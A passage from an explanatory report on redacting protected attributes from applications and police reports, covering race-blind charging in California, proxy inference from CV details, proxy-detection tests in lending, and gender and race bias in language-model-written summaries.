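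When the file contains no such information, *a* is one half and the selection rates must be equal. Isley and colleagues prove a general version of this and regard it as a drawback. If the women who apply are better qualified on average than the men, a component that selects both at the same rate penalises the women. Years of experience might also differ between groups, and few employers would want to hide them. A realistic aim is to let through only as much information about race as the job-related details carry.

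The inequality also assumes that the decision component has no other source of information. If it can consult a second source *S*, the limit rises from *I*(*A*; *R*) to *I*(*A*; *R*, *S*), which may be as high as if there had been no redaction. Second sources are easy to overlook:

- A link to a professional profile may lead to a photograph.
- Email addresses and social media handles often contain a name, so Isley and colleagues' redactor treated them as names. An application number contains nothing, but it reveals everything if the decision component can look it up in the applicant database.
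- A model with web search could combine Robinson's job title, employer and start date and find her on her current hotel's staff page.
- Two components may share a memory, so that notes the reader saved while it had the raw file turn up later in the decider's prompt.
- Error logs often include a copy of the input that caused the error, and a component with access to the logs has access to those applications.

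People can also infer a hidden proxy from other information. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues removed police officers' names from reports because prosecutors may remember which neighbourhoods the officers work in.

### Race-blind charging

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested their redactor on real felony cases at a large American district attorney's office in 2019 and 2020. Poggio (2025) identifies the office as San Francisco's in *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif*. A human prosecutor, in place of the decision component, decided whether to charge each suspect. The program masked stated race, physical details such as hair and eye colour, locations, officers' names, and the names and nicknames of everyone else involved. It left in people's sex, partly because this can help a prosecutor judge whether a fight was one-sided.

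On the first working morning after a suspect was booked into jail, a prosecutor read the redacted report, the proposed charges and some basic facts such as age and weight. The prosecutor then recorded a preliminary decision before speaking to any officers about the case. A day or two later, the same prosecutor saw the full file, including any photographs and video, and made the final decision. The prosecutor had to explain any change from the preliminary decision.

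In a sample of 30 reports, the redactor found 97 percent of the details that a team member had marked by hand, and 93 percent of what it removed had been marked. Each report had about a hundred such details, so the redactor missed roughly three per report. Not every miss matters, but a single surname might be enough to reveal a suspect's ethnicity.

To measure leakage, the team trained classifiers to predict whether a case involved a Black suspect. The AUC was 0.92 with the full report and all other information except the race field, and 0.75 with the redacted report. With the proposed charges alone it was 0.63, which is about as low as redaction could realistically bring it, since a prosecutor has to know the charges. A team member who read the redacted reports did slightly worse than the classifier, with an AUC of 0.65 when judging one case at a time and 0.70 when choosing between two.

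The developers' project page, Harvard Kennedy School's *Mitigating bias in charging decisions with automated race redaction*, calls the redaction "close to the theoretical limit". That description fits the human reader's results but is generous for the classifier's. Some of the classifier's extra success may have come from other facts that it and a prosecutor were both given, such as the suspect's age and whether the police had flagged a gang connection.

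The study found little or no effect on charging. Prosecutors eventually charged 57 percent of the cases that had a blind review and 52 percent of those that did not. After adjusting for differences between cases, the team estimated that blind review multiplied the odds of a charge by 0.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.4. They had expected little change because they had found no significant racial difference in the office's charging decisions over the previous six years. With only about 400 blind reviews, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Among suspects the team identified as Hispanic from their names, 68 percent were charged after a blind review and 51 percent without one, but this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

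The final decision was not isolated. In the study, it differed from the preliminary decision in 144 of 416 cases (35 percent). New evidence, such as a video, probably led to many of these changes, but prosecutors learned the suspect's race at the same time as they saw that evidence. The only protection at this stage is the written explanation, which may discourage prosecutors from changing a decision because of race but can't show that none did.

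In 2022, California passed a law requiring prosecutors across the state to use the two-stage procedure from January 2025. The law was still in force in August 2026, when the Commission on State Mandates ruled in *Race-Blind Charging* (2026) that the state must reimburse cities and counties for the cost. A prosecutor who doesn't know the redacted facts makes the first decision on whether to charge. Any clerk who redacts by hand must have no role in charging the case. Offices must record each change of decision and the reason for it, and counties must collect the data for research.

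The legal minimum is much less strict than the San Francisco pilot. Under guidelines from California's Department of Justice, an office has to remove only stated race or ethnicity, first and last names, and skin colour or complexion, and only from the narrative part of the police report. It may leave in the street and neighbourhood, which can reveal a lot about a person's race in a segregated city. The law also lets offices exempt ten kinds of case, including homicides, sex crimes, domestic violence and fights recorded on video. Another exemption is for hate crimes, where race can be part of the offence.

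In July 2025 Poggio reported that 34 of the state's 58 counties used software from the pilot's developers, which now relies on a language model and goes beyond the minimum by also removing addresses, neighbourhoods and business names. Prosecutors who used it estimated, without measuring, that blind review added about 20 percent to the time they spent on a case. San Francisco itself had not started, and its district attorney said the office needed another $1.4 million and about seven more staff.

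Costs vary widely. Santa Clara County told the Commission that it expected to spend about $4.3 million in the 2025–26 financial year, while the much smaller Sutter County, which pays for a commercial product, expected to spend $21,120. In the city of Sacramento, secretaries redact reports by hand, which takes them an average of 38 hours a month.

Whoever redacts a file sees the raw version, so redacting it to keep proxies out of the decision may expose the data to someone new. The San Bernardino County District Attorney built a redaction system in-house after concluding that using an outside academic institution did not appear to comply with data-security law.

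The best evidence on outcomes should come from a randomised trial. In a registration also titled *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) planned to divide 49,000 cases at five sites between blind review and the usual procedure. They calculated that if Black and Hispanic suspects were charged 2.75 percentage points more often and blind review removed nine-tenths of that gap, the trial would have an 81 percent chance of detecting the change. They also planned to check whether prosecutors become harsher towards everyone when they can't see names or neighbourhoods. The registration was last updated in December 2024 and lists no results.

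Public defenders told Poggio that blind charging comes too late, because police have already chosen whom to stop and arrest. Chohlas-Wood agrees that it can't correct disparities in arrests. A hotel that advertised its jobs mainly where White applicants would see them would have the same problem, because redacting applications can't add people who never applied.

### When anonymity backfires

Hiding a proxy can hurt the people this was meant to help. In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015), Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon evaluated a programme in which the French public employment service sent CVs to employers. Firms that chose to take part were randomly assigned to receive either anonymous CVs or CVs with names. Those that received anonymous CVs were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

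The economists offer two explanations. The first is that the firms that volunteered were not typical. If they already tended to treat minority candidates well, anonymity removed that advantage. The second, which Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also mention, is that employers may make allowances for a weakness in a CV when they know that the candidate belongs to a minority. For example, a recruiter might attribute a year's gap in employment to bad luck if the candidate comes from a district with few jobs. A recruiter who can't see where the candidate comes from won't make that allowance, which will hurt minority candidates more if they have more such gaps.

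This doesn't show that anonymous CVs generally backfire, because firms that refuse to volunteer might discriminate more, and anonymity could do more good there. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite another study in which anonymous applications led to more interviews for women and minorities. They also cite evidence that the benefit disappears at the interview, where the employer meets the candidate.

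Software may have the same problem as the French firms. Most of the recent models that Gao and colleagues audited slightly favoured Black names. If the hotel's model does too, replacing "Keisha" with a number will slightly reduce Robinson's chances, even though the redaction works as intended. If the hotel also leaves her dialect in place, it will remove the proxy that helps her and keep the one that probably harms her. An audit can reveal this, but the employer has to run it on the unredacted files before deciding what to hide.

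### What rewriting dialect can destroy

The case for isolation is strongest for dialect, because changing the dialect of a text affected models' judgements much more than changing a name did. But a redactor can't replace dialect with a placeholder, because dialect shapes the grammar of whole sentences. Removing it requires rewriting those sentences, which can change their meaning.

Suppose Robinson writes "I be handling the overbookings". In African American English, this "be" marks a habitual action, so she means that she regularly handles overbookings. A careless rewriter might produce "I am handling the overbookings", which sounds like a task she is only doing this week. "I been knew that system" means that she has known it for a long time, but a rewriter that treats "been" as an error might produce "I knew that system", which sounds as if she has since forgotten it. Both mistakes make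 her look less experienced. Because they would mainly affect speakers of the dialect, the rewriter would introduce a new source of discrimination.

Tone is harder to check than meaning. A front desk needs someone who can put tired guests at ease, and a warm, direct letter is some evidence of that. Rewriting may make it read like every other letter. A language model might also change a claim while improving the wording, for example by turning "I helped train the new people" into "I led staff training".

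Rewriting also hides real differences in skill. If the job includes writing formal emails to corporate clients, the hotel has a legitimate interest in whether applicants can write formal English, and it can't judge this from a letter that software has rewritten. Being able to switch between dialects might also be useful at a front desk, and rewriting hides that too. A short writing test that resembles the work would be a better measure than a cover letter, though the hotel would have to make sure that whatever marks the test doesn't penalise dialect for its own sake.

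The hotel would have to rewrite every letter, including those already in Standard American English. If it rewrote only the letters that software had flagged as dialect, their smooth style would become a proxy for race.

Even then, rewriting may not meet the condition for redaction. A model might rewrite "I been running this desk since 2019" as "I have run this desk since 2019", yet return "I have been running this desk since 2019" when given a Standard American English version of the same sentence. Both results are standard English and mean almost the same thing, but they are not identical, so the proof no longer applies and the decision component could in principle respond to the difference. An approved list is less prone to this problem because a reader that understands both versions will enter "front-desk experience: 7 years" for either one.

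## What can still be inferred after redaction?

Suppose the hotel has redacted Keisha Robinson's name, postcode and college and rewritten her dialect, but has left in three lines about her spare time. She registers voters before elections, coaches a double Dutch skipping team and sings in a gospel choir. Suppose too that Black applicants are twice as likely as White ones to mention registering voters, three times as likely to mention coaching double Dutch and four times as likely to mention singing in a gospel choir. These figures are likelihood ratios, the probability of a clue in one group divided by its probability in the other.

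If half the applicants are Black and half are White, the odds that Robinson is Black start at 1 to 1. Each independent clue multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24

The odds are now 24 to 1, a probability of 24/25, or 96 percent. The choir, the strongest clue, would give only 80 percent by itself. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one applicant in ten were Black, the odds would start at 1 to 9 and end at 24 to 9, a probability of about 73 percent.

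This multiplication works only if the clues are independent within each group, so that Black choir singers, for example, are no more likely to register voters than other Black applicants. But hobbies overlap, and one church may run both the choir and the voter drive. Each new ratio must then compare only people who share the earlier clues. If the second ratio falls from 3 to 2 and the third from 4 to 1.5, the odds reach only 6 to 1, or 86 percent. If everyone in the choir also does the other two things, those add no evidence, and the probability stays at 80 percent.

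Clues can also reveal more together than you would estimate by multiplying their individual strengths. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, imagine a school that admitted only boys until a certain year and then became co-educational. Attendance alone may be weak evidence of sex, because the school now has plenty of female graduates, and age alone is hardly evidence at all. But anyone who went there and is old enough to have left before the change must be a man. Weerts and colleagues call such a combination of features a complex proxy, whereas a simple proxy is a single feature that reveals the attribute by itself. People tend to think of simple proxies when they list features for a redactor to remove.

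Redactors also miss details they are meant to remove. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a CV sorter already in use, checked 300 CVs and found that the tool removed every email address but only 88 percent of phone numbers. It removed 97 percent of surnames, but only after the auditors fixed a bug that had stopped it from recognising names with a middle initial.

### What models recover from CVs without names

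In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models can infer from the lines that redactors usually leave in. They collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore and had a model write one CV for each, with a placeholder for the name. They then made 40 versions of each CV by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, with five versions for each combination of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian) and two genders. One version for a Malay man listed English and Malay, the martial art silat, crowd control at a mosque during Friday prayers, and gym workouts. Including the 100 originals, there were 4,100 CVs.

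The team asked models to guess each candidate's ethnicity and gender. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. An F1 score combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with the share of its guesses for that group that are right, and a perfect score is 1. Thirty-two working professionals in Singapore did about as well, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender. The prompt told the models to make a best guess based on stereotypes, so these scores don't measure what a model infers while scoring candidates.

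To find out which lines gave the candidates away, Tan and colleagues removed them one type at a time. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Lines left in the CV | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

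The model could infer ethnicity from languages alone. Languages did not help it infer gender, which it inferred from activities, volunteering and hobbies. In the gender column, no single type of line brought the score to 0.98, which shows that weak clues added up.

Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so their experiment doesn't show whether deleting only the languages would hide ethnicity. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether other details reveal it in *Beyond the Name*. They wrote 620 CVs for professional jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language. The CVs differed only in a passage about community involvement, activities and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background or, in the control versions, none.

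Nine open-weight models named the intended background 76 percent of the time. They were right every time when the passage was explicit. When the clues were faint, the best model was right 69 percent of the time and the worst 9 percent. Deleting the languages therefore wouldn't protect someone whose volunteering makes their background obvious. With fainter clues, the protection depends heavily on which model the employer uses, and an employer that switches to a better model may lose that protection even if the redactor stays the same.

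The near-perfect scores from Singapore are probably close to an upper limit. Tan and colleagues chose stereotyped markers, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women, and gave each candidate a full set of consistent markers. Real applicants are less consistent, and many list no hobbies. Even so, the classifier that Isley and colleagues trained on real admissions files predicted gender with an AUC of 0.812 after redaction.

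### Whether the remaining clues change decisions

Tan and colleagues also had 18 models judge the CVs. In one test, a model compared each version with the original CV, which had no extra section, and could declare a tie. The gap in win rates between the best-treated and worst-treated of the eight groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. Chinese men most often ranked highest, and Indian and Malay candidates tended to rank lowest. In a second test, the models scored each CV from 1 to 100, and the team counted how often each group got the top score for a job. The average gap was 6.3 percentage points. This measure exaggerates small differences, because a CV scoring one point below the best counts as a failure.

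Some of the gap may reflect relevance to the job, since a robotics club suggests technical ability as well as gender, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore ran a further test on four models, using CVs that differed only in the line listing languages. They had already excluded jobs that required a particular language. The Chinese-associated version did best in all four models, beating the worst group by between 0.8 points (Mistral Small 3.2) and 13.3 points (GPT-5-mini).

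The models weren't simply rewarding the number of languages, since the Caucasian versions listed more of them than the Chinese ones. But about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, and a manager there could reasonably value Mandarin even if the advertisement doesn't mention it. The test shows that the language line affected decisions, but not whether the models inferred the candidates' ethnicity and penalised them for it or just rated Mandarin as more useful than Tamil.

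Chen and Xiao, who kept languages constant, found almost no effect on scores. They put any general difference between minority and Anglo versions at less than 0.13 points out of 100. When the models had to choose between two CVs without allowing ties, they mostly chose whichever came first, and they selected minority versions at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo ones. The disparity disappeared once ties were allowed, and seven of the nine models then called at least 94 percent of pairs a tie.

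The Singapore gaps can't have the same cause, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties and ran every comparison in both orders. Perhaps languages produced most of the gap in Singapore, which would explain why the gap vanished when Chen and Xiao held languages constant. But the two teams also used different models, and the Sydney CVs were so strong that most models shortlisted everybody.

Ordinary descriptive wording can also matter. Most redactors would remove a name, title and pronouns but leave phrases like "technical lead" and "people manager". When Keita and colleagues changed only this kind of wording, the male-coded version raised the salary estimate in all eight tested combinations of model and prompt. The two phrases describe somewhat different work, so there might be a legitimate reason for different salary estimates.

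### Which features to remove next

Deleting more details achieves little at first. If the hotel removes the choir from Robinson's file, the odds that she is Black fall from 24 to 1 (96 percent) to 6 to 1 (86 percent). If it also removes the skipping team, they fall to 2 to 1 (67 percent). An employer needs some way to decide where to start and when to stop.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for individual features. Lenders often sort their variables into green, yellow and red lists, but Sharma points out that they have no agreed way of deciding which list a variable belongs on. Sharma works for Upstart, an American lending platform that funded the research and has patent applications pending on the methods, so it has a commercial interest in them.

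Average measures of correlation can miss features that reveal a protected attribute almost perfectly for a few people. Sharma examined a sample of 48,842 Americans from the 1994 census, of whom 106 were born in Jamaica. About 92 percent of those born in Jamaica were Black. Yet birth in Jamaica predicts race across the whole sample no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.50), because it applies to so few people. A flexible model could still learn to treat those 106 people differently.

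Sharma's test therefore looks for the most revealing part of a feature. For a category such as country of birth, it takes each value separately. For a number such as income, it divides the range into regions, for example ten regions with a tenth of the people in each. It then finds the share of each region's people who belong to the protected group and flags the feature if any share reaches a threshold *T*:

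*T* = *Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*)

Here *π* is the group's share of everyone in the data, and *B* is the strength of evidence needed to flag the feature. *B* is a likelihood ratio like those for Robinson's hobbies. Being in the region multiplies the odds of group membership by *B*, and the formula turns the resulting odds back into a share. Sharma uses *B* = 19 as an illustration. For a group that makes up half the data,

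*T* = (19 × 0.5) / (0.5 + 19 × 0.5) = 9.5 / 10 = 95 percent

For a group that makes up 3 percent,

*T* = (19 × 0.03) / (0.97 + 19 × 0.03) = 0.57 / 1.54 ≈ 37 percent

If a lender used a threshold of 95 percent for both groups, it would need far stronger evidence to flag a proxy for the smaller one. A feature would have to multiply the odds of belonging to that group by about 614, so the lender would miss most proxies for small minorities. Black people made up 9.6 percent of the census sample, which puts the threshold for that group at 67 percent, and the test easily flags birth in Jamaica.

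The formula applies the same standard to every group but doesn't determine what that standard should be. Sharma leaves *B* to the organisation and suggests looking at features people already accept, such as credit scores, which differ between racial groups. This may be sensible, but it lets a lender approve almost any feature by choosing a high enough *B*. Region size is also a choice. Small regions can reveal small pockets of a group but produce more false alarms, and a region containing one person will always have a share of either 0 or 100 percent. Sharma partly addresses this by using a cautious estimate of each share, which is lower when the region contains few people.

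The test's main weakness is that it examines one feature at a time. Robinson's hobbies have likelihood ratios of 2, 3 and 4. With equal numbers of Black and White applicants, the shares of applicants with each hobby who are of her race are 67, 75 and 80 percent, all below the 95 percent threshold. Among applicants with all three hobbies, the share is 96 percent, so the file reveals her race even though each hobby passes the test. Sharma acknowledges that the method covers only simple proxies.

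To detect complex proxies, an employer has to test all the features together for leakage, as Ceccon and colleagues do to measure proxy strength. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model for this check as for the decisions, since a simpler model might miss a combination that the decision component could find. A high AUC shows that the file leaks but not which line to delete, and several different deletions might reduce it by the same amount. If the employer tests enough combinations, groups and subgroups, some will look revealing by chance.

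Free text is harder still, since a cover letter has no columns to test. Sharma suggests using a classifier to flag passages that reveal a group and then rewriting them, but hasn't tested this.

### Adjusting a feature instead of deleting it

Lenders usually delete a variable they have identified as a proxy, and lose whatever it contributed to the prediction. Sharma proposes changing its values instead. For example, the length of someone's credit history helps predict whether they will repay a loan, but a history of forty years also reveals that they are well into middle age. A lender could record every history longer than fifteen years as fifteen. It would then know which borrowers had a long record without knowing which of them were oldest.

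Sharma's feature adjuster automates this idea. Let *x* be the proxy and *o* the person's other features. A second model, *g*, calculates a correction from the other features, and the decision component receives

*x*′ = *x* + *g*(*o*)

*g* is trained to reduce the group's share in the most revealing region of *x*′ while keeping its corrections small. This requires known or estimated group membership, but only during training.

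Sharma first tried this on artificial data, where every feature that had failed the proxy test passed after adjustment. When the original feature was a strong predictor, the adjusted version kept 68 to 90 percent of the accuracy that deleting the feature would have lost. Sharma then used Californian census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Sharma adjusted education because people without a high-school diploma were unusually likely to belong to the census category "some other race", which covered 11.7 percent of the sample.

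| Treatment of education | Highest share of the group in any region | Gain in AUC compared with deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29% | 0.010 |
| Light adjustment | 24% | 0.009 |
| Medium adjustment | 16% | 0.008 |
| Heavy adjustment | 14% | 0.005 |
| Random noise | 20% | 0.000 |

The medium adjustment brought the group's share close to its population average and kept about three-quarters of the benefit of knowing someone's education. Random noise left more of the proxy in place and removed all of the benefit. But education was already a weak proxy. Sharma flagged it by setting *B* to 3, and at *B* = 19 the threshold would have been 72 percent, far above education's 29 percent.

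There is a more serious problem with using the adjuster for isolation. The decision component receives the other features, *o*, as well as the adjusted one. The correction depends only on *o*, so a flexible enough model could in principle learn to calculate it and subtract it again:

*x* = *x*′ − *g*(*o*)

The adjuster makes one column look less revealing, but the adjusted data as a whole contain exactly as much information about group membership as the original data. This may partly explain why so much accuracy survives. It doesn't contradict Sharma's results, which concern only what a single feature reveals. But an employer that wants to limit what the decision component could infer would do better to cap the value, as in the credit history example, because capping destroys information that no later calculation can recover.

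### When a proxy is also relevant

None of these tests measures whether a detail is relevant to the decision. In the 1994 census sample, 94 percent of the people who worked in private households were women, and Sharma's test flags that occupation as a proxy for being female. But a hotel hiring housekeepers would want to know about that experience. Speaking Spanish is evidence that an applicant is Hispanic, and it is also useful at a front desk with Spanish-speaking guests. A postcode may reveal a borrower's race, but a mortgage lender needs to know where the house is. Deleting such details would deprive the employer or lender of relevant evidence, but the decision component may use them as stand-ins for the protected attribute if they are kept.

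The first argument for removal is that relevance is easy to claim, since almost any variable improves a prediction slightly and the gain may be trivial. Deleting education from Sharma's income model reduced its AUC only from 0.896 to 0.887. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who work on discrimination in American lending, describes modelling teams that refuse to give up any accuracy. One interviewee recalled modellers arguing that a change of 0.000001 in AUC mattered. Another asked why the same lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it, yet wouldn't accept a similar loss to reduce a racial disparity.

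Most of the lenders' staff in those interviews said they mainly removed one variable at a time, retrained the model and looked at what changed. This method is unreliable when two variables carry much the same information about race. Removing either one changes very little because the model can still use the other, so both appear harmless. A lender that wants to remove proxies would have to remove such variables in groups, and may then lose more accuracy than any single test suggested.

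One argument against removing volunteering and clubs from CVs is that applicants with little paid experience may have nothing else to show. When models compared CVs in Tan and colleagues' tests, those with the extra section generally beat the same CVs without it, with average win rates between 56 and 65 percent. An employer that deletes these lines therefore has to delete them for everyone, or applicants whose lines remain will have an advantage.

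Removal can also make a model less accurate about particular groups. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines 79,251 personal loans from an American online lending platform that didn't use race or gender in pricing. If a lender prices loans according to risk, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. Loans to women returned 9.1 percent a year and loans to men 8.3 percent, which suggests that women paid too much for their risk. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent, less than loans to any other racial group, so Black borrowers got relatively good terms.

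The platform wouldn't share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs. It overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, and adding race and gender corrected both errors. This is good evidence that a model can treat a group unfairly because it doesn't account for group membership. It is weaker evidence for keeping any particular proxy, since the team added race and gender directly, rather than proxies for them. They also had to estimate borrowers' race and gender from names and other details. Better calibration would raise the price of loans for Black borrowers.

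Neither case settles whether to remove every detail, but the arguments for removal are much stronger when a detail has little to do with the job. Few employers need to know about a gospel choir. When a detail is relevant, an employer can often pass on only the relevant part. For the housekeeping job, it could record "five years of cleaning and laundry" without saying that the work was in private homes. For the front desk, it could replace a list of languages with "can check in a guest in Spanish", and leave that out if the hotel has no Spanish-speaking guests.

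Such an entry is still a proxy. Suppose one applicant in ten is Hispanic, and 60 percent of Hispanic applicants and 10 percent of other applicants can check in a guest in Spanish. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the probability that an applicant is Hispanic from 10 to 40 percent. If the hotel also left in two unrelated hobbies with likelihood ratios of 3 and 4, the probability would reach 89 percent. Removing irrelevant details is therefore most worthwhile when the employer has to keep a relevant one.

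## How do summaries carry protected information forward?

A busy hotel might ask a language model to read each application and write up the relevant parts, with entries such as "can check in a guest in Spanish". The write-up is an intermediate summary, meaning a text, score sheet or vector (a list of numbers) that one component produces about a person and another uses. Suppose the hotel's first model reads Keisha Robinson's whole file and writes a hundred words about her. Software then deletes her name from the summary, and a second model scores her from it without ever receiving the file.

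The applicant's name may already have influenced what the first model wrote, so deleting it from the summary may not isolate the second model from it. For an applicant called Keisha, the first model might write "friendly and dependable, with front-desk experience", and for an applicant called Emily with the same file, "has run a hotel front desk for seven years". Neither summary contains a name, so the software finds nothing to delete. The second model may then score Emily higher because her summary describes more experience, which is a legitimate reason to prefer an applicant.

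Let *m*(*x*, *p*) be the summary that the first model writes from a name *p* and the rest of the file *x*, and let *ρ* be the software that deletes names. The second model receives *ρ*(*m*(*x*, *p*)), so the name can't affect its score as long as

*ρ*(*m*(*x*, Keisha)) = *ρ*(*m*(*x*, Emily))

The two sentences above break this condition. Deleting a name from a summary doesn't restore the seven years that the first model left out.

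A correspondence audit will miss the problem if the auditor tests only the second model, whose input has no name to swap. The auditor has to submit the whole application to the first model under each name and compare the final scores.

### CVs written for different names

The clearest evidence that deletion can come too late concerns CVs that models wrote in German. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) started with 30 profiles from a job-matching platform. Each held one person's answers to a questionnaire about skills, experience and preferences, but no name, age, gender or ethnicity. The study paired every profile with 40 names, ten for each combination of two genders and two ethnicities (German and Turkish), and had each model write a CV for all 1,200 pairings. Because every profile appeared with every name, any systematic difference between the men's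 and women's CVs must come from the names.

The team then deleted the personal details section and every other mention of the name from the CVs, and replaced gendered job titles with a shared form. "Beraterin", a female consultant, became "Berater", while "Kaufmann" and "Kauffrau" (salesman and saleswoman) both became "Kauf-mann/-frau". They trained a simple classifier to predict the gender or ethnicity of the assigned name from how often each word appeared, with extra weight on words that few CVs contained. They tested it on unseen profiles and repeated this with 30 different splits of the profiles.

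| Model that wrote the CVs | AUC for gender | AUC for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.900 | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.915 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.683 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.754 | 0.503 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.686 | 0.579 |

The classifier got the gender right for 82.5 percent of GPT-4o-mini's CVs and 87.7 percent of Gemini's, using only about five to seven words on average. The most useful word was "Fachkraft", a grammatically neutral term for a specialist, which pointed to a woman in all 30 repeats for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Qwen3-8B. The cleaning rule merged the gendered words "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" into "Fach-mann/-frau" but left "Fachkraft" unchanged, so the choice between the merged and neutral forms could still reveal gender. In GPT-4o-mini's CVs, the merged form pointed to a man, apparently because the model wrote "Fachmann" for men but used "Fachkraft" more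 often than "Fachfrau" for women.

A person checking these CVs for stereotypes would probably have missed this. Leininger and colleagues compared the CVs with standard lists of assertive and cooperative words and found no consistent difference between the men's and women's CVs. They recommend neutralising words like "Fachkraft" as well, but they didn't test how well a classifier would do without them.

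The classifier's predictions of ethnicity were close to chance for most of the models. For GPT-4o-mini, the word it used most often was "Muttersprache" (mother tongue), mainly from phrases that gave Turkish as the candidate's mother tongue, but the word had almost no weight in the predictions. A more flexible classifier might find more signs of ethnicity, though this one predicted gender well.

None of this proves that decisions are biased, as Leininger and colleagues stress. A second model may treat "Fachkraft" and "Fachmann" as the same, and in Chen and Xiao's tests leakage hardly affected scores. The risk is greater if the second model's training data contain label bias, which could teach it to mark down "Fachkraft".

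The German models also had more freedom than a summariser should have, because the prompt told them to fill in missing details realistically. Studies that let the model invent more found cruder differences. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) reports that GPT wrote CVs with less experience for women's names than for men's, and that its CVs for Asian and Hispanic names suggested that the applicants were immigrants.

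Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* describes an experiment that added a scoring step. ChatGPT wrote almost 17,300 CVs for each gender, covering 54 occupations, and then scored them from 1 to 100. It made the women younger and less experienced than the men, and gave their CVs lower scores. If the names were still on the CVs, they may have affected the scores too. But even a fair scorer would have rated the men's CVs higher, because the model had invented more experience for them. Job applicants who get a chatbot to write their CVs run a similar risk, and an employer can't correct it by redacting the CVs.

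### Summaries of the same file

A model that summarises an existing file has less room to invent details, but it still selects what to leave out. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six models summarise CVs and comment on each candidate's suitability for a role. They used 525 synthetic CVs and 1,175 from a public dataset, and made versions of each with first names typical of Black and White men and women. They also made versions of the synthetic CVs with matching awards, volunteering and clubs, such as mentoring for Black Girls Code in one and Girls Who Code in another.

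The team measured how long, readable, positive and subjective each summary was, and how favourably it portrayed the candidate. For each measure, model and prompt setting, they tested whether the average differed between two groups. At most 3 percent of the tests found a significant difference by gender, but up to 20 percent found one by race. The worst model, Mixtral 8x7B, had summaries that differed by race in about 17 percent of tests on average, and Command-R showed no differences.

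These percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants. Seshadri and colleagues seem to overlook this when they suggest that, in the worst case, 20 percent of candidates would be "depicted in less preferable ways". A significant result shows that two averages differ, but not by how much or in whose favour. With hundreds of CVs, even a tiny difference can be significant. Where the clubs differed, the summaries should have differed a little too.

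The researchers also asked six recruitment professionals to choose between pairs of summaries that differed in style. Four preferred summaries that put numbers on a candidate's achievements, and one preferred summaries without numbers. The automated measures detected such differences, so they capture some things that recruiters care about. But the recruiters never compared summaries written for Black and White names, so it is unknown whether the differences between those summaries would have changed their decisions.

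The team didn't check whether swapping one White name for another would also change the summaries. They did run this control in a separate test of embedding models, where swapping names within a group changed the rankings about as much as swapping names between groups. Averaging over a hundred names per group should make this less of a problem for the summaries.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) provides better evidence about what summaries leave out. Rickman took descriptions of 617 older people's needs from a London council's records and used Llama 3 to make a male and a female version of each, checking that the two matched in length sentence by sentence. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

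Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure, but Google's Gemma did. Gemma's summaries used about 5 percent more physical-health terms for men than for women (15,065 against 14,391) and about 8 percent more mental-health terms. They described men's medical histories or needs as "complex" more often than women's, and 18 of their 19 uses of "disabled" referred to men. Summaries of women more often began by describing the document, with phrases like "The text describes", instead of the person's condition.

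In one pair, the man's summary said that he had been in hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Rickman checked whether the models were inventing illnesses for men by searching for cases where any of 54 medical terms appeared in a summary but not in the original notes. She found only 18 across all the summaries, so the differences arose mainly because the models left things out of the women's summaries.

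This is more worrying than a preference for "Fachkraft". A council could remove "Mr" and "Mrs" from the summaries, but the chest infection would still be missing, and a care manager might reasonably visit the man first. Rickman didn't test whether care managers would decide differently. The summaries of women were also more positive in tone. That would probably help a job applicant but may hurt someone who needs care, so we can't tell from tone alone who benefits.

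Gemma and Llama 3 were small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how current models behave. Llama 3 may also have had an advantage because it had also prepared the texts. Still, the results suggest that biased omission is avoidable, and that an organisation can't assume one model will behave like another of similar size and age.

Averages may also hide the worst cases. BART, an older model in the same study, used the word "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few uses for the difference to be statistically significant. But one sentence about a woman's "unwise decisions" could still influence the person who reads it. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines CV summaries for effects among the extreme cases that averages miss.

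Suppose summaries of one application usually score 75 at the hotel, but under the name Keisha, one in twenty leaves out her management experience and scores 55. Her average falls only one point, to 74. But the hotel interviews people who score above 70, so one time in twenty she would lose an interview that Emily would get.

### Stored vectors

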